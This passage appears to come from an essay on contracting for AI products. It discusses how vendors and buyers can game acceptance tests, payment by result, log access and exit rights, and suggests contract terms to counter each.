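An acceptance test makes the purchase depend on how the product performs on cases the vendor has never seen. The silent run by Dutta and colleagues had many of the features such a test needs. They froze the model's version and settings, used patients from a later period than the training data, and finished before considering clinical use. A vendor can game an acceptance test by obtaining similar cases in advance, having its staff secretly correct the output, or asking for repeated attempts. With 500 cases and a pass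 mark of 90%, a product with a true accuracy of 88% has about a 9% chance of passing a single test, but nearly a 40% chance of passing at least one of five. The contract should therefore limit the number of attempts and require new cases for each. A buyer who wants out of the deal could choose unusually hard cases, so an outsider should draw them at random.

Payment by result ties the fee to something the buyer values, such as each enquiry resolved. The vendor then has a reason to make it hard for customers to reach a person, because an enquiry may count as resolved when the customer gives up. The buyer can make this harder to get away with by counting repeat contacts by phone, email and chat, and by calling a random sample of customers. The buyer can cheat too, by sending the AI agent only the hardest enquiries or recording successes as failures. Payment by result works less well for outcomes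 that the vendor barely controls. The vendor of a sepsis alert system can't make nurses respond to the alerts, and would probably charge more to cover the risk that they don't.

Access to logs lets the buyer check the vendor's account of what happened. The logs should include every input and output, the model version, and each time a person stepped in. Waste Management's dispute with SAP shows why the contract should also say how long the vendor must keep the logs. A vendor can technically comply by sending monthly summaries, leaving out failed attempts or supplying unreadable files, so the buyer should export the raw logs during the pilot and compare a sample with its own records. The buyer could also misuse the logs, for instance by passing them to a competitor that wants to copy the product, so the vendor may reasonably restrict who can see them.

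Exit rights let the buyer leave without a penalty if the product misses an agreed result. A vendor can weaken them by setting the notice deadline before the results arrive, or by storing the buyer's data in a format that no other product can use. A buyer can abuse them by threatening to leave over a trivial miss unless the vendor lowers the price, so the contract should say how large a miss counts. The buyer's own managers may be the bigger obstacle, because leaving means admitting they chose badly. The contract should therefore end on a fixed date unless someone independent of the project confirms that the product achieved the agreed result.
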